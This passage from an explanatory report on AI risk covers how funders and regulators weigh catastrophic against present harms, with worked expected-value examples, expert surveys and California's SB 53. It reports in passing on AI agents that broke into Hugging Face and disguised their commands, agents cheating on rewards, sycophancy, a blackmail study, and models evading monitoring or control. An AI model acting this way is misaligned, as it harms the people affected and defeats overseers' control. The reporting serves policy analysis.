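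Six of the seven changes are the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly failed the corrected test. The larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. Based on the published p-value, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect therefore remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely. In June, people also rated immediate risks as clearly more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

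This is good evidence about what people say shortly after reading a few headlines, but weaker evidence about attention over months of news coverage. The questions also let people rate each risk separately, so they could worry about extinction without becoming less concerned about bias, whereas an editor has to choose which stories go on the front page. In a news release from the University of Zurich, Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present ones.

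The experiments provide even less evidence about how money and political time are allocated. Foundation boards and ministers answer to donors, lobbyists and voters, and they have fixed amounts of money and time to divide. They could give less to present harms even if the public cared about those harms as much as before.

### Research money and people

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown very quickly. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million went to a new organisation for alignment research.

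A large programme on the other side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations concerned with democracy, education, work, the arts and security. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving alone would spend about ten times that yearly average in 2026.

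That ratio is a rough guide at best. It leaves out governments, universities, the companies' own spending and many other donors. Some of Humanity AI's money will also go to things other than research on harm. Coefficient Giving doesn't only fund work on distant dangers. It is giving more than $70 million to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, which had already harmed the company.

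A large gap in funding doesn't show crowding out either. Crowding out occurs only if money spent on AI safety would otherwise have gone to work on present harms from AI. This seems unlikely in Coefficient Giving's case, because its other causes include global health, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. If AI safety displaces anything in its budget, it is more likely to be research on malaria than research on biased hiring software. The foundation says it is also increasing its giving to global health and animal welfare.

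The Ford Foundation, a major funder of work on present harms, maintained its support for one prominent group after the warnings of 2023. In 2021 it gave Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the institute $1.1 million over two years. A single grant can't show a trend, but this one is evidence against a sudden loss of interest.

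The pattern is similar at conferences, where the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, while safety papers multiplied. Because the conferences were also growing, ethics kept a share of roughly 5% to 7%. Without the three specialist ethics conferences, its share in 2025 was 4.2%, which Silva and Oduro report as a fall. The overall numbers show no sign that the field is shrinking, though ethics might have grown faster if safety had not become so popular.

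Competition for people may be a more serious problem than competition for grants. Coefficient Giving says that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries to compete for talent. Higher pay may lead graduates who could study either deceptive models or wrongful arrests to choose deceptive models, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

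The separation between safety and ethics research is a problem even when both fields are well funded. Roytburg and Miller found that more than 80% of collaborations stay within one field or the other. This makes it less likely that someone who knows how to detect sycophancy in a model will work with someone who has interviewed the users it harmed.

### Political time

Competition between future risks and present harms is easiest to imagine in a legislature, which can hold only so many hearings and pass only so many bills. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. The Lords also accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled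 out.

Two events in the autumn of 2023 give conflicting evidence on whether warnings about the future crowd out present harms. At the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The British government said existing international bodies were better placed to handle the other problems. In the same week, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities.

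These examples show that politicians can put extreme risks first or deal with both kinds together. They don't show what either government would have done without the warnings, and neither do the experiments on newspaper readers. One way to find out would be to compare hearings and bills on present harms in countries where talk of extinction became common with those in similar countries where it didn't.

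### The charge that the warnings serve the companies

Some critics go further and say that AI companies promote distant dangers because doing so serves their interests. Critics repeated the charge in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development and Altman and Musk responded favourably.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. Karpf added in a summary of the argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called Amodei's proposals relatively toothless and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

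The blogger Scott Alexander replied in October with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), which distinguishes three versions of the charge. The first is that the warnings are advertising, since a machine capable of killing everyone must also be capable of running a business. The second is that the companies want to keep plagiarism and water use out of the news. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, in which a few large companies persuade governments that only they can be trusted with a dangerous technology. Alexander calls all three "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

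His best evidence is that the worries predate the companies. Amodei took part in a long discussion about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he was not working in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he talked on a podcast about how to get competing developers to cooperate on safety. This makes it very unlikely that he invented the concern to sell shares in 2026.

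Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists known as the "godfathers" of AI. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried. Other people were willing to give up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, a refusal that could have cost him $2 million in shares.

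Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he resigned to speak freely. Alexander also gives no figure for concern among company staff to compare with the academics' answers. The resignations are still good evidence that the warnings are not advertising, because people seldom promote a former employer at their own expense.

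His remaining argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". This works well against the advertising theory, since few firms attract customers by warning that their product may kill them. It works less well against regulatory capture, because a large company might rationally accept strict rules if it could afford to follow them and its smaller rivals could not.

Alexander therefore refutes the claim that the warnings are insincere, but Karpf's argument doesn't depend on insincerity. A chief executive can fully believe a warning and still prefer the remedies that cost the company least. Anthropic's decision to sell shares is weak evidence about what Amodei believes, because he may think that stopping alone would let a less careful competitor take the lead. The decision is much better evidence that outsiders shouldn't rely on voluntary restraint.

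The companies' recent conduct doesn't fit the idea of a planned distraction very well. OpenAI drew attention to present harm by publishing its own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. Its agents' attack on Hugging Face made an abstract danger concrete and led to a subpoena. But OpenAI confirmed the takeover of the German wiki only after Reuters had reported it. That delay looks more like ordinary corporate caution about any bad news than a preference for distant dangers over present ones.

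Critics of AI warnings have also had their motives questioned. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting attacks on people who warn about AI because they want AI left unregulated. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are spreading the warnings too. Since both sides have funders with a stake in the outcome, knowing who paid for an argument can't settle whether it is right.

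A company's motives matter most when nobody else can check its claims. Anthropic released the code for its blackmail study, so sceptics can rerun the test, but they can't check OpenAI's figures on distressed users or any company's account of a model it has not released.

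## How can a possible catastrophe and a recorded harm be compared?

A funder with one budget may have to choose between a harm that happens every year and one that has never happened. The usual method is to compare their expected harm, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. That puts both on one scale, but the funder also needs to know how much of each harm the money would prevent.

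In a hypothetical example, harm A kills 1,000 people every year. Harm B has never happened, but it would kill a million. If B has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year (0.001 × 1,000,000), the same as A's.

Now suppose that a programme against A would prevent 20% of its deaths, saving 200 people a year. A programme against B would cost the same and cut B's probability by 5% of whatever it now is. If p is the yearly probability of B, the programme against B saves an average of

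p × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000p lives a year

This is more than 200 only if p is above 0.4%. If p is between 0.1% and 0.4%, B is the greater expected harm, but spending the money on A still saves more lives. Two people can therefore agree that B is the greater risk but disagree about whether to fund work on it.

### How the ranking moves

At the break-even probability, both programmes save the same number of lives:

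break-even probability = (A's yearly deaths × share prevented) / (B's deaths × share of its probability removed)

Changing one input at a time shows how much depends on each.

| Change to the example | B comes first if its yearly probability is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.4% |
| The programme against A prevents 40% of deaths | 0.8% |
| The programme against B costs twice as much | 0.8% |
| The programme against B cuts its probability by only 1% | 2% |
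| B would kill 100,000 people | 4% |
| B would kill 10 million people | 0.04% |

Uncertainties in several inputs multiply. If B might kill between 100,000 and 10 million people, and the programme might cut its probability by between 1% and 20%, the break-even point could be anywhere from 0.01% to 20%.

The toll of A seems certain only because the example sets it at 1,000. In reality, nobody knows whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. The 5% is probably the hardest number to estimate, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a programme has averted.

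### Harm that nobody can undo

Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, so A does irreversible harm too. But if a programme to reduce A fails this year, its managers can change it next year, whereas some catastrophes would leave nobody able to try again. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an AI alignment non-profit, warned of this kind of event in September 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

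In the example, irreversibility increases B's death toll. If B killed a million people a year for 50 years because nobody could regain control, the toll would rise from 1 million to 50 million, and the break-even probability would fall from 0.4% to 0.008%.

Some remedies are also hard to reverse. If strict licensing drove all but two or three companies out of the AI business, a later government could not easily bring the others back.

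### Where money already goes

The first money spent on a problem usually achieves more than later money, because the first researchers can take the easiest and most promising projects. A funder may therefore favour a neglected problem. In the example, the 20% and the 5% already include this advantage, because they are what the next programme would achieve given what others are already doing, so giving B a bonus for being neglected would count it twice.

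If twenty similar programmes against B were already running, the next one might cut B's probability by 1% instead of 5%, and the break-even point would rise to 2%. This matters for research on extreme AI risks, which is less neglected now that philanthropic funding for it has grown quickly.

Diminishing returns are also a reason to split the budget. Suppose half the budget, spent on either programme, achieves 70% of what the full budget would. If B's probability is exactly 0.4%, spending everything on A or everything on B saves 200 lives a year, but dividing the money equally saves 280.

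### Paying for better evidence

Sometimes the best use of money is to find out more. Suppose the funder thinks there is an 80% chance that p is only 0.05% and a 20% chance that it is 1.5%. The average is 0.34%, so the programme against B would save an expected 170 lives a year, and the funder should choose A, which saves 200.

If a study could reveal the true value of p, the funder would still choose A in the more likely case, but would switch to B in the other case and save 750 lives a year. The average over both cases is 310 (0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 750), so knowing the answer would save an average of 110 more lives a year. A study that used a tenth of one year's budget would mean about 20 fewer lives saved. It would make up for that loss within a year if it had roughly a one in five chance of settling the question.

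A study has this kind of value only if it could change the decision. If everyone agreed that p was between 1% and 5%, a more exact figure would not change it, because the whole range is above 0.4%.

Waiting to see whether B happens is a poor way to estimate p. If p is 0.4%, there is a 96% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, and if p is ten times smaller, the chance is 99.6%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore hardly help to distinguish between the two values. Tests and companies' records of use are better ways to narrow the range.

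### What people already harmed are owed

A funder might think it unfair to let people go on dying from a known fault while spending money on something that may never happen. The funder could allow for this by giving deaths from A more weight. If each counts twice, the break-even probability doubles to 0.8%.

It isn't obvious why they should count twice. The 200 people the programme would save next year are not the people who have already died, and nobody can name them, or the victims of B, in advance. Fairness to existing victims and their families is a reason to compensate them and to give a full account of what happened, but deciding what to prevent next is a separate question.

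Fairness has more to do with who should pay. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who is most vulnerable to AI risks and who should deal with them. The experts considered users and the affected public the most vulnerable, but put most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose models and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. If the company whose product causes A had to pay for the programme against it, a public funder could spend its own budget on B. That would remove much of the conflict over money, though both programmes might still need the same few engineers.

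### What 272 experts think is likely

Saeri and colleagues conducted their study mainly to rank the risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists university researchers, risk managers at financial firms, government policymakers and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes among the participants.

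The experts considered 24 types of risk, from discrimination to weapons. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that both make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

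If nothing changes, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe within five years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as a race between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
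| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The order within the table means little, since only 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom. The inclusion of the false information category is more surprising. It covers falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, while deliberate disinformation has its own category. Its chance of catastrophe is the lowest of the five, so it must be in the table because the experts believe it will probably do considerable harm short of catastrophe. An everyday fault can therefore rank beside weapons when people judge the whole range of outcomes.

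Overreliance and unsafe use, the category closest to the claims in the chatbot lawsuits, ranked only 20th for severity. It ranked eighth when all the experts, whatever their field, named the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may stand out more, or that the experts cared about something the severity scale didn't measure.

With pragmatic efforts, the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and from competitive dynamics to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality and unemployment, and none fell below 5%. These reductions are much larger than the 5% in the example, but they describe what every government and company might achieve together, at an unspecified cost. The study did not assess which measures would work or how easy each risk would be to reduce.

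Several features of the panel may have pushed the estimates up. Its members were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and some had volunteered. People who have spent years studying a risk such as the concentration of power probably think it is serious. The experts also disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was, so an average of 20% doesn't mean that most of them would have answered 20%.

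### Deaths, dollars or democracy

The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or caused intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. These outcomes differ greatly. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, roughly the value American agencies use, a loss of $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the threshold for deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match. They think a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

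Financial losses may account for much of the 10%. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. If experts added up losses over five years, a type of AI fraud that cost $20 billion a year would almost reach the new threshold without any single disaster.

A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, five times the break-even point in the example. But the example is about a million deaths, while the experts' 10% may mostly refer to financial losses. For a funder who counts only lives, B comes first only if events that would kill a million people account for at least a fifth of that 10%. The published averages don't show that share.

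The risks are also hard to combine. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring the overall chance of catastrophe from the individual estimates, because they didn't estimate the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Some categories also overlap. For instance, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

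A much stricter definition gives much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths and estimated the probability at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Even the lowest estimate could put B first. Spread over ten years, it is 0.001% a year, twice the break-even point of 0.0005% for a harm of that size, provided that the programme can cut the probability by 5%.

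Experts also disagree about which catastrophes to blame on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes some who thought AI would play a part in nearly every route to catastrophe, and others who saw large risks unrelated to AI. An AI safety programme can reduce only the risk that AI adds, so p should include only that risk.

### Two surveys that asked different questions

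Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to disagree about extinction. In one, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 4,260 researchers in 92 countries answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words in June and July 2024. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

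The 3% for existential risk depends on how the researchers grouped the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives about 12%, which is more than any single category, although some answers fell into more than one. Concerns about how people use AI also add up to more when grouped, with nearly 25% of the answers mentioning some kind of misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Only 0.9% named fraud, even though scams are the largest group in recent batches of the AI Incident Database.

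*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions that 2,778 researchers made in October 2023. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which shows that some people gave much higher figures. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers in which more than half put the probability at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but the median was already 10% for one version of the 2023 question.

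The two results are compatible. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance of extinction at some point and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% is good evidence that extinction doesn't preoccupy most researchers, but it doesn't show that they think it unlikely. Ananya Karanam, who coded most of the answers at University College London, wrote that the answers were valuable for showing how researchers currently see the risks, not for predicting the future. Neither survey included a question about where extra money would do the most good.

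Each team has criticised the other's approach. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to the framing of the extinction question. Katja Grace, who led the other survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that 15% of those invited took part, compared with about 4% for the London survey, and that her invitation didn't mention risk. Respondents to her survey who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%.

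That last finding is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take the survey and so skewed the result. It also raises doubt about how much weight to give a probability from someone who has hardly thought about the subject.

Wording and audience can change the answers greatly. When researchers put a version of Grace's question to people attending a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer was around 50%. Grace also describes an experiment by another team, in which respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace calls this result extreme and says that, as far as she knows, it has been observed only once.

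A difference that large would reverse the ranking in the example. A 5% chance over a century is about 0.05% a year. If B would kill all 8 billion people alive, the programme against B would save an average of 200,000 lives a year, compared with 200 for the programme against A. If the probability of B were a million times smaller, the programme against B would save an average of one life every five years.

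### The case for doing without the numbers

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor decline to put probabilities on their own predictions. They object to basing policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe because they think such estimates are poorly founded. An insurer can estimate from past fires how many houses will burn down, and an astronomer can work out from an asteroid's orbit whether it is likely to hit the Earth. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or a comparably exact theory of how one would happen. The surveys support this objection, since a good method of estimation should not lead one group to an estimate of 5% and another to 50%.

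Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal and to rely mainly on resilience, the ability to withstand a shock and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures against a superintelligence could make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. For example, a law that let only a few companies build powerful models could increase the inequality that such technologies often bring.

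In the example, resilience measures such as offline backups and spare hospital capacity might cut B's toll from a million deaths to 900,000, which is worth as much as cutting B's probability by 10%. They would also help in a natural pandemic or an ordinary cyberattack, so they are worth something even if p is zero.

Resilience is much less useful against a harm that leaves no chance of recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs. In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI lost control of its agents, but by its own calculation, monitoring software it already had would have raised the alarm in time.

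Grace answers people who distrust the numbers differently. She argues that we can't avoid guessing about the future, because every policy is already a bet on some guess. A funder who cares only about saving the most lives and puts the whole budget into A is acting as if p were below 0.4%. A funder who declines to name a figure is still making a bet, and others will find it harder to criticise.

This is right, but it doesn't make any particular figure reliable. A funder can also work with a range. If every defensible estimate of p is above 0.4%, or every one is below it, the funder doesn't need an exact figure. If the range includes 0.4%, the funder has good reason to split the budget or to pay for better evidence. Grace herself says the survey's figures are often more a reason for urgent further study than for acting on the exact numbers, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that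 governments reduce uncertainty.

Forecasts with deadlines could help compare a possible catastrophe with a recorded harm, because people can check them. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, soon after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This case may not fit the exact terms of the question, and a single case is little evidence of how accurate a forecaster is, but several hundred would show whose probabilities to trust.

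### Precaution and its costs

The precautionary principle, from environmental policy, is another way to act without a precise probability. In its moderate form, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In a stricter form, developers must prove that a product is safe before they release it, much as the signatories of the 2023 open letter demanded.

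The moderate form still needs some estimate of costs and benefits to determine which measures are cost-effective. The strict form leaves out the harm that caution can do. Suppose that the programme against B delayed useful medical software and so caused 100 deaths a year. Its net benefit would be 50,000p − 100 lives a year, and the break-even probability would rise from 0.4% to 0.6%. If p were 0.1%, the programme would prevent an average of 50 deaths a year and cause 100.

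The same test applies to measures against recorded harms, such as a ban on chatbots discussing suicide.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

When the possible harm is large enough, expected value can justify spending money on almost anything. If B would kill 8 billion people, the programme against it comes first whenever the yearly probability is above 1 in 2 million. If B would also prevent a trillion future lives, that threshold falls to about 1 in 250 million. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a huge reward in return. However little you believe him, he can raise the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

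One response is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, but people can divide one risk into many smaller ones, such as separate routes to the same disaster, until each falls below it. A better response is to ask whether anyone can know that the programme helps. Nobody can reliably distinguish a probability of 1 in 10 million from 1 in a billion. When probabilities are this small, a programme might easily raise the risk by as much as its supporters hope to lower it, for example by drawing attention to a dangerous method.

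Most people who worry about an AI catastrophe don't think the chance of one is tiny. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Someone who accepts that figure doesn't need Pascal's reasoning to justify precautions, since householders insure against much less likely events. Critics of people who hold this view should dispute the 10% rather than the practice of multiplying probabilities by outcomes.

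The effect of a single programme may be tiny even if the risk is not. Cutting a yearly risk of 0.05% by 5% changes the outcome in about one year out of 40,000. Safety rules for cars also change each driver's risk very slightly, but they apply to millions of drivers, so we can later count the lives they saved. A programme against extinction will almost certainly produce no visible result, whether it works or not. Its funders need some other sign of progress, such as fewer dangerous failures in tests that developers haven't used in training.

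### Measures that serve both

The funder may not have to choose between A and B. Suppose a third programme, at the same cost, prevents 15% of the deaths from A and cuts the probability of B by 4%. It saves 150 + 40,000p lives a year. That is more than the programme against A saves if p is above 0.125%, and more than the programme against B saves if p is below 1.5%, so between those values the combined programme is the best of the three. It does this even though it is less effective against A than the first programme and less effective against B than the second. It also makes the dispute over p less important, because people who think p is 0.2% and people who think it is 1% can support the same programme.

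Saeri and colleagues note that safeguards in a model can in principle reduce many risks at once, since the same model can write disinformation and help with cyberattacks. Research on training may have a similarly wide effect, since the sycophancy of GPT-4o and the cheating by OpenAI's agents both followed training that rewarded the wrong thing. Better methods for catching such mistakes early could protect lonely users and companies like Hugging Face.

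Other measures help with only one of the two problems, or make one worse. Safeguards on leading companies' models don't stop a fraudster with an open-weight model, and they hindered Hugging Face's staff after the break-in. Closer monitoring of conversations could reveal both a suicidal teenager and an agent looking for a way out of its test environment, but the teenager has a much stronger claim to privacy.

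## What do regulators act on, and how much proof do they wait for?

A government that regulates AI before the evidence is clear may adopt rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to harm it could have prevented. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. The report makes no policy recommendations. It also covers fewer risks than the previous edition, leaving out bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on dangers from the most capable systems.

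How much proof a government needs depends on what it plans to do. Suppose a rule would prevent $1 billion of damage if a suspected danger proved real. A rule that costs $10 million would break even if the chance of the danger being real were 1%, while one that costs $500 million would need a 50% chance.

Some companies have acted on very little proof. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The laboratory trial from summer 2025 later found no significant benefit to novices. The safeguards may still have been sensible, since a company can relax them when better evidence arrives.

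### Can a demand for evidence be a way of stalling?

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, saying that policy must be based on empirical evidence and science. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) list the veto among several calls for evidence that they think could delay useful rules.

They argue that the available evidence is skewed, so anyone who relies on it will overlook some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the fault but never published an explanation. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A tester can easily catch a model insulting an ethnic group, but not the subtler associations it makes between groups and traits. A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle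 Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues also compare the AI industry with tobacco companies, which called for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". He was asking for proof that already existed, because the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody had comparable proof in 2025 that AI would cause a catastrophe, which weakens the comparison. A call for evidence can also be right even when it suits an industry.

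Casper and colleagues' main proposal doesn't depend on the comparison. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules, which usually cost much less and can produce the missing evidence.

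They list 15 such measures, including a register of the largest models, risk assessments by outsiders, regular reports on how people use a model after its release, and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States had fully adopted only one, a national institute to study AI.

Companies may object that the paperwork is a burden and will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that legislators would pass stricter rules only if the evidence persuaded them to. That is a good answer for the public, but it may not reassure a company's lawyers. The paper quotes legal advice warning companies about engineers who put dangers in writing, because a plaintiff might find the documents. Given that concern, a law requiring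 written risk assessments can't guarantee that they will be candid.

The work the paper criticised included a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other researchers, who wanted a high standard of evidence for policies that commit a government heavily. Casper and colleagues found the article's recommendations too vague and complained that it had not disclosed five authors' ties to companies.

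The two sides have since moved closer. In July 2025 the same 17 researchers and three others acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and listed several of their own company ties. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, make large companies disclose more, and monitor harm afterwards. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who can lose their accounts or be sued if they break a model's safeguards to test it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls on policymakers to set up reporting by leading developers to generate evidence.

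Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI. But AI companies own much of the data needed to measure those risks, so a government that followed this advice might wait indefinitely.

### California's law on catastrophic risk

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. It is mostly process regulation, but it requires companies to produce evidence mainly about catastrophes, whereas the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues propose apply to every kind of risk.

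The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
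- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Information from a model doesn't count if people can get it in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model. This is a test of marginal risk relative to the internet and libraries, so a company can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's would have given the same answer.

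The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new model. They must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

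- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls or monitoring and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception must be reported only if it happens outside a test designed to produce it, so a staged result like those in the 2026 sabotage study would not need a report. This exception is reasonable because without it, the company that searched hardest for failures would have the worst official record. But it also means that the state may not learn of a failure until it happens outside such a test.

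Legislators changed these definitions several times. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the July 2025 version set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. The final law has a lower threshold for casualties, but legislators also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a September Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

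Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody was physically injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The law's deception clause comes closest to applying, because reviewers found that some agents had disguised their commands. But the disguise would also have had to undermine OpenAI's controls or monitoring and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Pho also reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers its narrowing a mistake.

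OpenAI now also wants California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It asked the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). One real break-in seems to have changed the company's position more than years of warnings had, although it may also have expected stricter rules whatever position it took.

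### Who checks the companies?
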